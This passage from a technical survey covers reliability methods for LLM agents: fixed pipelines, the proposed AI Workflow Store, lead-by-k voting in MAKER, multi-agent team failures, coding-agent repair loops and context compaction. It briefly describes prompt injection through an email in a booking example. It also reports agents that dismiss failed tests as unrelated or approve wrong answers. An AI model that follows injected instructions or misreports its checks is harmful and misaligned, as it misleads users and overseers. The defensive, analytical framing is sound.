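Fixed-plan pipelines fail most obviously when they meet a case that the plan did not foresee. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft that repairs faults in a cloud network. One of its fixed programs stopped working when a firmware update changed the format of a command's output. Agentless had a less visible failure. It fell behind the commercial agents on reports that gave no clue to where the bug was, because those agents could keep searching. Yang and colleagues add that fixed pipelines struggle when a repair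 needs several rounds of changes, each building on the last.

Designers can keep an early error from ruining later steps by carrying several candidates forward, as Agentless does with its three files and four sets of edit locations, or by adding routes back to earlier steps. Each route back adds paths to test, and a pipeline with enough of these routes is close to being an agent.

Replacing the model can also break a pipeline, because programmers have tuned its prompts, gates and thresholds to the old model's behavior. Xu and colleagues ran their medical workflow on six models. Its success rate ranged from 72% to 88%, compared with 28% to 60% for agents that followed the written document, so the structure reduced the dependence on the model but did not remove it. In one case out of five, some models succeeded and others failed, so a case that worked during development could fail after the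 switch. Stage tests help because an engineer can rerun them on the new model before customers use it.

Adding structure to a procedure does little to help an agent with steps that need judgement. In one procedure, the agent must decide whether a mismatch in a company's name and address is a typing error or a sign of fraud. Xu and colleagues found that success stayed low however they presented the procedure. On warehouse inspections, one model did better with the plain document (80%) than with the compiled workflow (50%).

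### The AI Workflow Store

Nobody can write a pipeline by hand for everything that people might ask of a personal assistant. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) proposes that teams of AI agents write the pipelines and that users share them.

One example is a request to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended in a recent email. A typical agent decides each step as it goes. It searches the inbox for Bob, extracts the listing and dates, and books the stay. It may pick the wrong Bob, or an email it reads may contain hidden instructions from an attacker (a prompt injection).

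A carefully engineered workflow might instead have a model judge whether each incoming email recommends a place to stay. If it does, and the link leads to a trusted booking site, the email program shows a booking button. The user decides whether to click it. An attacker who fools the model can do little more than make a button appear in the wrong place, although the model could still get the dates wrong.

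In the proposed store, a local agent matches each request to a workflow in a shared repository. If none fits, a team of agents in the background gathers requirements, compares designs, writes the workflow, attacks it to find weaknesses and releases it in stages. This would take far longer than improvising, but everyone who later makes a similar request could reuse the result. The proposal depends on the hypotheses that this process produces more reliable behaviour and that enough requests are alike to justify the extra work.

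This approach is less flexible. A user whose request matches no existing workflow must either wait for a new one or let the agent improvise, which brings back the original risks. Letting the agent chain several workflows together covers more requests, but nobody has tested the combination. The agent may also choose a workflow that doesn't suit the request. Workflows need continual maintenance because the services they rely on keep changing. A shared repository is also an attractive target for attackers, since one sabotaged workflow could reach many users. Geambasu and colleagues acknowledge all of these problems in their paper, which sets out a vision and reports no experiments.

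Several narrower systems test parts of the idea. The workflows of Trooskens and colleagues completed 96% of a set of structured tasks without calling a model at run time, and recovered the cost of writing them after about 17 uses. Their invoice-reading workflow still had to call a model, and it got 80.0% of key fields right, the same as using the model directly.

Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, turned recordings of agents operating apps into programs. Nine of 20 attempts failed, and none of the three models produced a working program for placing a marker on a map. The successful programs broke even after 1.4 to 15.5 uses. Six of them succeeded on 178 of 180 new tasks, while agents succeeded on 157. Most of that difference came from one calendar task, on which the program succeeded 30 times out of 30 and the agent 14. On the other tasks, the programs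 succeeded 148 times out of 150 and the agents 143.

The savings also shrink when failed attempts and rare tasks are included. Each use of a program saved at least 93% of the tokens an agent would have needed, but the total saving was 17.3% in simulations based on real sequences of requests.

Malik's system at Microsoft has the longest record in real use. It starts with an agent and replaces it in stages with a fixed program. After ten successful runs, at least 90% of them with the same sequence of actions, the system fixes the steps and uses the model only for interpretation. After 50 more successes and a human review, it can remove the model. Over eight months, the share of incidents handled by fully fixed programs rose from zero to about 45%, and the cost per incident fell by more than 70%. The figures come from one organisation with no comparison group, so some of the fall may have other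 causes.

By the earlier formula, even 50 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%, so reliability depends heavily on what happens after promotion. When the firmware update broke the fixed program, the system detected the failure and brought the model back to read the new format, then removed it again after a series of clean runs. That worked because the program failed visibly. If the update had swapped two columns of numbers, the program might have kept running and acted on the wrong ones.

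## Voting and teams of agents

A reply can have the right format and still be wrong, and many tasks have no external check to catch the mistake. In those cases, the scaffold can send the model the same question several times and compare the replies. If the wrong answers differ from one another, the most common answer is probably right.

### Majority voting and lead-by-k voting

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each call to the model is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The majority of five calls is then right with probability 0.94. If each call is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability only 0.32, and adding more calls lowers this towards zero. Voting makes the model's more likely answer even more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right.

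When there are more than two possible answers, the right one only needs more votes than any other answer. A model that is right 40% of the time does well in a large vote if its mistakes are spread over ten different answers, but badly if half of its calls give the same wrong answer.

Taking the same number of votes on every question is wasteful, because most questions are easy. In lead-by-k voting, the scaffold keeps calling the model until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote ends on the right answer with probability

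1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

A sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k, with j votes against it, has probability p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. If every vote is swapped, the wrong answer wins, and the probability is p^j × (1 − p)^(j+k). The first sequence is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. This ratio is the same for every j, so it gives the odds that the vote ends correctly. At p = 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead makes an error about 99 times less likely.

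### MAKER and the million-step puzzle

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this kind of voting in a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. By the formula p^s, a model that gets 99% of moves right has practically no chance of getting them all right.

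MAKER uses a separate call for every move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the new position. It receives none of the earlier replies, so a long history cannot degrade its answer. The scaffold holds a lead-by-k vote on each move, and two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the new position match exactly. If a reply has a "red flag", meaning it is too long or has the wrong format, the scaffold discards it and calls the model again.

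If every step has the same p, the chance of completing all s steps is the chance of winning one vote, raised to the power s. The table shows the result for 20 disks at p = 0.99.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
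| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead, k, from three votes to four takes a third more calls and nearly triples the chance of success. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task about 100 times as long would need a lead only one vote larger.

Voting on each step keeps the cost down. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at once, two calls would rarely agree on the whole sequence. Reaching the same lead in votes would then cost about 23,000 times as much, according to the formula that Meyerson and colleagues derive.

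The actual run used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model not specially trained for reasoning. Its error rate on replies of normal length was around 1 in 1,000, and the calculated chance of success with k = 3 was at least 95%. The run completed all 1,048,575 steps with zero errors. The scaffold settled the vast majority of steps within the first few votes.

The red flags mattered because they removed mistakes that tended to affect more than one vote on the same step. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, usually because the model had become confused and was repeating the same reasoning. Such replies were too rare to change the average error rate much. But when the researchers accepted long replies and repaired bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than independent errors would produce. The final system cut replies off at 750 tokens.

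One step still needed 18 votes. The wrong sample replies from that step misread a list of disks and took the bottom disk of a peg for the top one. They proposed the same illegal move but wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split their votes between two answers.

### What the result depends on

Voting requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step, and high average accuracy does not guarantee this. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces swap places along a row. This puzzle is far shorter, taking 143 moves for n = 11 and 168 for n = 12. With one move per call and lead-by-3 voting, the reasoning model o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of attempts at n = 11 but only 16% at n = 12.

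The model made almost no errors on most moves, but from n = 12 onwards it got a few hard ones wrong more than half the time. By the voting formula, if the model gets a step right 40% of the time (p = 0.4), a lead-by-3 vote picks the right answer 23% of the time and a lead-by-10 vote less than 2% of the time. More voting therefore makes an error on such a step more likely, and one error is enough to fail the whole task.

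When repeated calls disagree about a move, Pushkin and Abbé's remedy has the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one. The scaffold then votes on what these predictions imply for the disputed move. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a little later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. This raised success at n = 12 from 16% to 56%. If all the initial calls agree on a wrong move, though, the system accepts it without looking ahead.

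Voting also requires answers that are easy to compare. Hanoi moves are easy to compare because they are either identical or different, but two correct patches for the same bug may have almost no lines in common. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, though that judgment could also be wrong.

Finally, the researchers gave MAKER the division into steps and a two-rule strategy, so it did not have to work out how to solve the puzzle. The rules were to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary program could follow these rules perfectly, but they wanted to test execution separately from planning.

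In a preliminary experiment, the model divided the work itself, splitting large multiplications into smaller ones and voting on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, it solved every product of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six digits. Most office work is much harder to divide than multiplication, and nobody has shown that MAKER's reliability carries over to it.

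### When the voters share a mistake

All of these formulas assume independent errors. *Odds Law* (2026) estimates how much is lost when voters tend to be wrong together. If γ is the correlation between voters, then n of them give a vote about as stable as

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent voters would. At γ = 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten, and adding more hardly helps. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reaches the same limit by calculating the variance of the vote.

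How often the vote is wrong depends on how often a shared cause misleads most of the voters, so it cannot be determined from the correlation alone. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple model with nine voters. On 95% of questions each voter errs independently with probability 0.1, while on the other 5% something misleads them all and each errs with probability 0.8. A single voter is wrong 13.5% of the time and the majority of nine about 5% of the time. Nearly all the remaining errors come from the misleading questions, so extra voters cannot remove them. Grouping the voters into three teams of three, each reporting only its majority answer, makes almost no difference (5.1% instead of 5.0%).

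Errors seem to be more independent on some tasks than on others. Before the full Hanoi run, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps and found no step that it got wrong both times, so its errors were random. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models had to predict how individual people would vote, and Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of them. Five runs represented the worst-served group no better than one run did.

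Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not tell which one. (Part of the shortfall probably comes from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones.)

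*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found similar agreement among hundreds of models on general benchmarks. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, which suggests that voting may become less useful for catching the remaining errors as models improve.

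A panel of different models can beat repeated calls to one model if the models' errors differ enough, which *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) identifies as the decisive condition. The paper also uses the panel's level of agreement to measure confidence, so the system can decline to answer when the panel is divided. This catches errors that differ between models, but if the models share a misconception, the system will give a wrong answer with high confidence.

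### Agents that debate

Voting combines answers that separate model calls produce independently, while agents in a team read each other's work and may delegate tasks, divide them up or criticise the results. Discussion could correct mistakes that voting misses, but it also makes the agents less independent.

A fair test has to account for the number of calls, since a team makes many more than one agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which five agents answered a question and then debated it. On average over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single run scored 67.0%, the debate scored 71.5%, and a simple vote on the agents' answers before the debate scored 74.7%. Debating therefore took more calls than voting on the initial answers and gave a worse result.

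A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability 0.3, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability 0.1. Average accuracy then moves towards 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%. A group that starts at 60% gains from debate and one that starts at 80% loses. (In reality, an agent's chance of switching probably depends on how many others disagree with it.)

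Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the same pattern across nine published studies. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single-agent methods that also used several samples or a matched budget. Teams had beaten a single run in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they showed no gain over repeated sampling.

If every agent has the same information, messages between them can only help them use it better, and more independent samples might do that just as well. Agents with different evidence have more to gain from talking, if they share it and interpret it correctly. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, which split the evidence between agents, one open-weight model failed to do this, and its debates scored below chance on four-option questions.

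*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require several linked facts, giving each the same total number of reasoning tokens. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

They attribute this to information lost when one agent summarises its work for another, since a summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the full context did. Their argument assumes that the single agent uses its whole context well. They expect teams to become competitive when the context is too long or cluttered for the single agent to do so.

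### Where teams gain and lose

Question-answering tests leave out much of what agents do, such as searching and using tools over many steps. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team on such tasks:

- **Independent:** several agents work in parallel without communicating, and a final call joins their outputs together.
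- **Centralised:** an orchestrator hands out the work, checks the results and combines them.
- **Decentralised:** the agents discuss the task with each other over several rounds and try to reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also exchange messages directly.

The first version of the study, from December 2025, covered 180 combinations of model, team and benchmark. The researchers later extended it to 260 combinations, using six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the tools and prompts the same and matched the total reasoning budget. The table gives average success rates across models.

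| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
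| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

The large gain in finance came from work that divides naturally. One agent could read regulatory news, another could read a company's filings, and a third could assess the effect on the company's operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent did these tasks one after another and explored each less deeply.

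Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to craft the object. The team used much of its budget on messages, although the task needed very little discussion.

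Kim and colleagues' best-supported finding is that teams help less when one agent already does well. When a single agent succeeded more than roughly 45% of the time, adding more agents tended to reduce performance, with a small exception on Workbench. Averaged over all six benchmarks, decentralised teams succeeded 47.7% of the time and single agents 46.6%, but the teams took 26 turns per task while single agents took seven.

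In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary of the study for Google's blog, Kim and Liu (2026) wrote that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. According to the later version of the paper, these figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as one agent. The independent teams' poor results are also weak evidence about voting, because the final call joined the agents' outputs without comparing them.

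The results also call for caution because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 tasks on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so individual scores there are uncertain by about 20 points either way. The researchers didn't tune the prompts for each model, and the strongest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old. Equal budgets make the comparison of designs fair, but people often use teams because they want to spend more on a task than one agent can use effectively.

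### How teams fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025) developed MAST, the best-known classification of team failures. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it covers 1,642 records of runs from seven team frameworks and has 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification of results. For example, an agent might ignore its assigned role, fail to pass on what it knows, or approve a wrong answer.

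Better instructions do not seem to be enough. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the first version of the study tried clearer roles and better orchestration, and neither solved the problem. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the study's further conclusion that better models will be "insufficient to address the full taxonomy". That prediction dates from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

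*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports such failures in forecasting experiments. In one, agents criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, so the team produced a confident forecast based on very little.

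Verification failures are particularly harmful because they hide other failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own diagnostic agents and found that verification failures strongly predicted that the whole task would fail. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that failed team runs often finish without an error message. It also found that several models disagreed when asked to identify the cause of a failure, so automatic diagnosis may not help much.

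### A theory of agents that check each other

Checks between agents can do more than a vote if each check covers a different part of the task. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses such networks with mathematics from error-correcting codes, which recover data lost in transmission. The paper divides a task into many small claims, each either right or wrong. Some agents judge single claims, and others check whether a small group of claims is consistent.

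Their example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with an arithmetic slip in step 3. Suppose the agents responsible for steps 1 and 2 approve them, but those responsible for steps 3 and 4 return nothing. If a joint check of steps 1, 2 and 4 passes, step 4 must be right, because a joint check passes only when every claim it covers is right. If a joint check of steps 1, 2 and 3 fails, step 3 must be wrong, even though no agent has judged it directly. A failed check identifies the faulty claim only when all the other claims it covers are known to be right.

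The theory allows an agent to abstain, a check to return no verdict, and a message to get lost. It uses the rates of these three failures to predict what share of claims a large network will leave unresolved. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that the three failures have different effects, so a designer should find out which one is limiting the network before trying to reduce it. They also show that small clusters of claims can remain unresolved however many rounds the agents run, and that adding checks that link these clusters to other claims can allow them to be resolved. If all the agents are answering the same question, the arrangement of the network hardly matters, and a majority vote is enough.

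These results hold only if failures are independent and the network has few short loops, through which an agent's own message could return to it as apparent confirmation. Every verdict an agent does return must also be correct. This is a reasonable approximation for a program that checks formal proofs, but a poor one for agents that criticise each other's opinions, since they can be confidently wrong. Software tests fall in between, because faulty code can pass every test in a fixed set.

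## Coding agents that run code and repair it

A coding agent can run a program and read the output, whereas in a debate between agents every message comes from a model. The coding agent can therefore find out within a step or two that it was wrong about the code.

### One bug fix, step by step

Take the username bug again, where the faulty pattern appears in two versions of the check. If the agent forgets the second version when it makes its first edit, the run might go like this:

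| Stage | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Receives the bug report | A name with a line break at the end gets through |
| Search | Searches the project for the name of the check | One file, containing two versions of the check |
| Reproduce | Runs a short script that submits such a name to both versions | Both accept it |
| Edit | Replaces `$` with `\Z` in the first version | Confirmation of the edit |
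| Test | Runs the script again | The first version rejects the name, but the second still accepts it |
| Revise | Makes the same change in the second version | Confirmation of the edit |
| Test again | Runs the script and the project's existing tests | Both versions reject the name, and the existing tests pass |
| Stop | Submits the patch | Nothing |

The scaffold's side of this is a short loop:

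```
context = instructions + bug report + tool descriptions
repeat at most max_steps times:
    if context is nearly full:
        context = compact(context)      # shorten the history
    request = model(context)
    if request is "submit":
        return the patch                # the model says it is done
    result = run(request)               # search, edit, test...
    context = context + request + result
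    if cost > budget:
        stop                            # out of money
stop                                    # out of steps
```

Only the "submit" rule depends on the state of the repair, and it relies on the model's assessment of its own work. The step and cost limits stop runs that are making no progress, but they also stop slow runs that would have succeeded.

Engineers often call this act-observe loop ReAct. It lets the model submit without testing anything, whereas a generate-test-repair loop requires testing. According to Rombaut, Aider's scaffold runs a linter and the tests after the model's edits and sends any errors back, up to a fixed number of times.

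A loop doesn't guarantee that the model will use the results well. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares two runs on another Django bug, in which a number formatter lost precision. The developers fixed it by changing one line. Both runs used the same scaffold and took almost the same number of actions. Claude 4 Sonnet read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked it several times before submitting. GPT-4, a much older model, also found the right file, but it edited the code repeatedly, made 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

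### Why running the code helps

Asking a model to reconsider its patch gives it no new facts. If it wrote the patch on the mistaken assumption that `$` matches only at the very end of a text, it will probably repeat the mistake on a second reading and approve the faulty pattern. It may catch a slip, but may also abandon a right answer, as agents in debates sometimes do. Running a three-line script exposes the mistake because Python applies its actual rules for `$`. Anthropic calls such results "ground truth" and considers it crucial for agents to get them at each step.

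The model still chooses what to run, and the signals available to it differ in what they can reveal.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler or syntax check | Code that breaks the rules of the language, such as a missing quotation mark | Valid code that does the wrong thing |
| Linter (a program that looks for suspicious code without running it) | Likely slips, such as a misspelled variable name | Mistakes in the logic |
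| Existing tests | Damage to behaviour that the developers already test, such as an ordinary username that Django now rejects | Whether the reported bug is gone |
| Tests that the agent writes | Whether the reported fault still occurs | Errors that follow from the agent's own misreading of the report |

Passing the existing tests is weak evidence that a bug is gone. They normally passed while the bug was there, so they would also pass if the agent changed nothing. A new test can detect whether the bug is still there, but the agent has to write it from its own understanding of the problem.

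*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where an agent called OpenHands misdiagnosed a fault. A mathematics library gave a wrong answer when dividing polynomials. OpenHands reproduced the fault but blamed the way the library handled symbols. Its repairs led to new error messages that were less and less related to the original fault, and it added more code to deal with each one. Its own test cases eventually gave the expected output, but the patch failed the library's test of division.

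### How 13 scaffolds arrange the loop

Rombaut studied how agents organise this work by comparing 13 scaffolds, chosen from 22 candidates because they are built for coding, have readable source code and differ in design. Rombaut excluded Anthropic's Claude Code because the company distributes it only in compiled form. For one version of each scaffold, Rombaut traced the main loop and classified the scaffold on 12 features, such as which tools the model gets and what happens when the context fills up. One person made all the classifications, with help from AI assistants, but each claim comes with a file name and line number so others can check it.

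Rombaut found five basic loops:

- **ReAct:** the model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next action.
- **Generate-test-repair:** the scaffold tests the model's edits and returns the errors.
- **Plan-execute:** the model writes a plan before carrying it out.
- **Multi-attempt retry:** the scaffold starts the task afresh, sometimes with a different model.
- **Tree search:** the scaffold goes back to an earlier point in a run and tries a different action from there.

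Eleven of the 13 scaffolds combine several of these. SWE-agent, for example, can make several complete ReAct runs and have a reviewer model pick the best. The two exceptions, Agentless and mini-swe-agent, are deliberately simple. Mini-swe-agent's only tool is a command line.

The table arranges the scaffolds by their main form of control, from the least flexible to the most.

| Main form of control | Scaffolds | How it explores |
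|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | Agentless | Each stage runs once, with no way back |
| User-driven loop | Aider | The user starts each round of edits, and the scaffold tests and repairs within it |
| ReAct loop | SWE-agent, OpenHands, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, mini-swe-agent, Cline, OpenCode | The model chooses every action in a single line of work |
| Phased loop | AutoCodeRover, Prometheus | The model has different tools in each phase |
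| Depth-first tree search | DARS-Agent | The scaffold samples several actions at certain points, and a critic chooses one |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Moatless Tools | The scaffold scores every branch and returns to the promising ones |

Most scaffolds combine different loops, so a label such as "ReAct agent" leaves out much of what could explain a result. Rombaut did not measure success rates, so the study describes the range of designs but does not show which work best.

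### Tree search over patches

An agent in a ReAct loop can undo a bad edit, but the failed attempt stays in its context and may influence what it does next. Tree search instead returns to a point before the mistake, but it takes more model calls, and the scaffold needs a way to judge the branches.

DARS-Agent branches only at certain actions, such as editing a file or submitting a patch. It generates several alternatives, and the same model that proposed them then acts as critic and picks one, so it may repeat its own mistakes. Nothing that happens later changes the scores of earlier choices.

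Moatless Tools revises earlier scores using Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go-playing program AlphaGo also used. Each step receives a reward between −100 and +100, and the scaffold passes later rewards back to the steps that led to them. Suppose patch A first scores 60 and patch B scores 50, so the search continues from A. If two continuations of A score −40 and −80, the average for that branch falls to −20, and B becomes the better choice. The scaffold also counts visits to each branch so that it tries less-visited ones too. But a model supplies the rewards, so the search can still favour a wrong patch that the model scores highly.

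Before trying another branch, the scaffold must restore the state of the work at the branching point. This includes the edited files, the conversation up to that step, and any other changes that commands made, such as newly installed packages. DARS-Agent resets its container (an isolated environment for running programs) and replays every command from the start up to that step. Branching at step 30 therefore requires rerunning 30 commands, including any slow tests, and a command that behaves differently the second time will leave a different state. Moatless Tools keeps edits in memory and gives each branch its own copy, which takes much less computation. Neither method can undo an action outside the agent's environment, such as sending an email.

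The search may end with several finished patches. DARS-Agent uses a separately trained reviewer to choose among them, and Moatless Tools compares all the completed runs. If the wrong patch is chosen, the issue stays unresolved even when the search has found a correct one. Agentless failed on some issues this way at its final step.

### What successful runs have in common

Majgaonkar and colleagues studied runs of three agents on two versions of SWE-bench. Failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Successful patches were also more likely to change the right files. On SWE-bench Verified, 92 to 96% of them changed every file the developers had changed, compared with 59 to 67% of failed patches. Only about 30% of successful patches changed every function the developers had changed, because there is often more than one place to fix a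 bug.

Rombaut cites a study by Ceka and colleagues with similar results. Finding the bug was the main bottleneck, and agents that wrote tests early succeeded more often.

Hard tasks take more steps whether or not the agent succeeds, so these findings don't show that an agent should give up when a run gets long. Mehtiyev and Assunção analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents, nearly all of which had attempted the same 500 tasks. Each agent's failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than its successful ones. But when the researchers compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs.

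Neither comparison shows whether extra steps help, because one mixes easy and hard tasks and the other mixes weak and strong agents. Comparing repeated runs of one agent on one task would avoid both problems, but these data contain only one run of each agent on each task.

The advice to read first and test often has the same problem. Agents that made their first edit later solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent more of their steps on checking (0.50). But each agent behaved in much the same way on small and large repairs, so the correlations reflect differences between the 19 agents, and a better model may both read more carefully and write better patches. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, started editing at once and solved 15% of the tasks. The agents using Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, typically made their first edit after about nine steps and solved 78 to 79%.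 Making the older model wait nine steps before editing would hardly have closed that gap. One agent also solved 78% of the tasks with almost no testing.

Early tests raise a similar problem. A bug report with a clear example is easier to turn into a test, and the bug is probably easier to fix.

### What happens when agents write more tests, or fewer

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by changing the behaviour of a single model. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) begins with ordinary runs in mini-swe-agent, where the model decides whether to write tests. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of 500 tasks and created new test files on only 2.4%. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created new test files on 97.6%.

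The researchers then asked two models to write new test files and told two others not to.

| Model | Instruction | Tasks where the model changed as asked | Solved before | Solved after | 95% interval for the change (points) | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% |
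| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% |

The success rate changed by at most 2.6 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Kimi K2 Thinking read half as many tokens without its test files. The files may still have helped slightly, since both models that had to work without them solved slightly fewer issues, and the intervals include a loss of about six percentage points.

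GPT-5.2's total did not change with the new prompt because it solved 27 issues that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved. The new prompt may have caused few of these changes, since repeated runs with the same prompt also give different results. The researchers do not attribute the differences to the prompt alone, because they tried each prompt only once per task and some of the original runs used a different version of the scaffold.

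The experiment also provides little evidence about the value of running code, because models that wrote no test files could still run the project's own tests or try something out with a one-line command. Models used even the test files largely to see what the code was doing. Those that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for an issue contained about 20 statements that print a value and only five that check one.

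The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Strong agents tend to check more, but asking a given model for extra test files does little. Either the model gets the same information in other ways, or frequent checking is mostly a sign of a good model. To find out which, researchers would need to run an experiment that stops a model from running code at all.

### How coding agents fail

Majgaonkar and colleagues found that 33 to 41% of the failed patches they examined on SWE-bench Verified missed at least one file that the developers had changed.

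Finding the right file is often not enough, though. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, even though the developers' fix for each changed at most ten lines in one file. The best agent on each task found that file, but in ten cases it misjudged which part of the design to repair.

One of these bugs was in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On some screens, Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution for display. It then saved the doubled value, so the resolution went from 200 to 400 to 800 as the user saved and reloaded the figure. The agent edited four files to try to prevent the doubling on screen. The developers' three-line repair saved the original value instead. The agents' patches for these tasks typically passed the agents' own tests, so running code gave no warning. (Some of the 12 failures may be the benchmark's fault, given the faulty tests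 that OpenAI's audit found.)

Agents can also get stuck. Rombaut cites work by Bouzenia and Pradel, who found that failing runs tend to repeat the same cycle of actions without adapting. Majgaonkar and colleagues describe a run in which Prometheus correctly worked out why a code checker was ignoring its settings, but then kept gathering information about those settings until it reached a limit, without ever writing a patch.

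Other runs end too soon. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build features in stages, records whether the agent stopped after a successful check, without any check, or despite a failure. An agent may dismiss a failed test as an old problem unrelated to its changes. It could verify this by running the same test on the original code, and *FeatureArc* records whether any such evidence supports the claim. If the agent is wrong, a defect from one stage can make later stages fail.

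### What a summary loses

Long runs eventually fill the context. The usual remedy is compaction, in which a model replaces the older history with a summary. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agents now compact the history routinely, well before the context is full, because models often get worse as the context grows.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how well an agent finishes a task after its history is compressed. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs, interrupted a successful run partway through, and had one of 12 models compress the history to a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary. On average, it completed 56.7% of the tasks. With the best summariser, Claude Opus 5, it completed 68.5%.

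When the summary left something out, the agent often repeated work until it ran out of steps. The agent tended to stop too early when the summary presented a tentative finding as settled.

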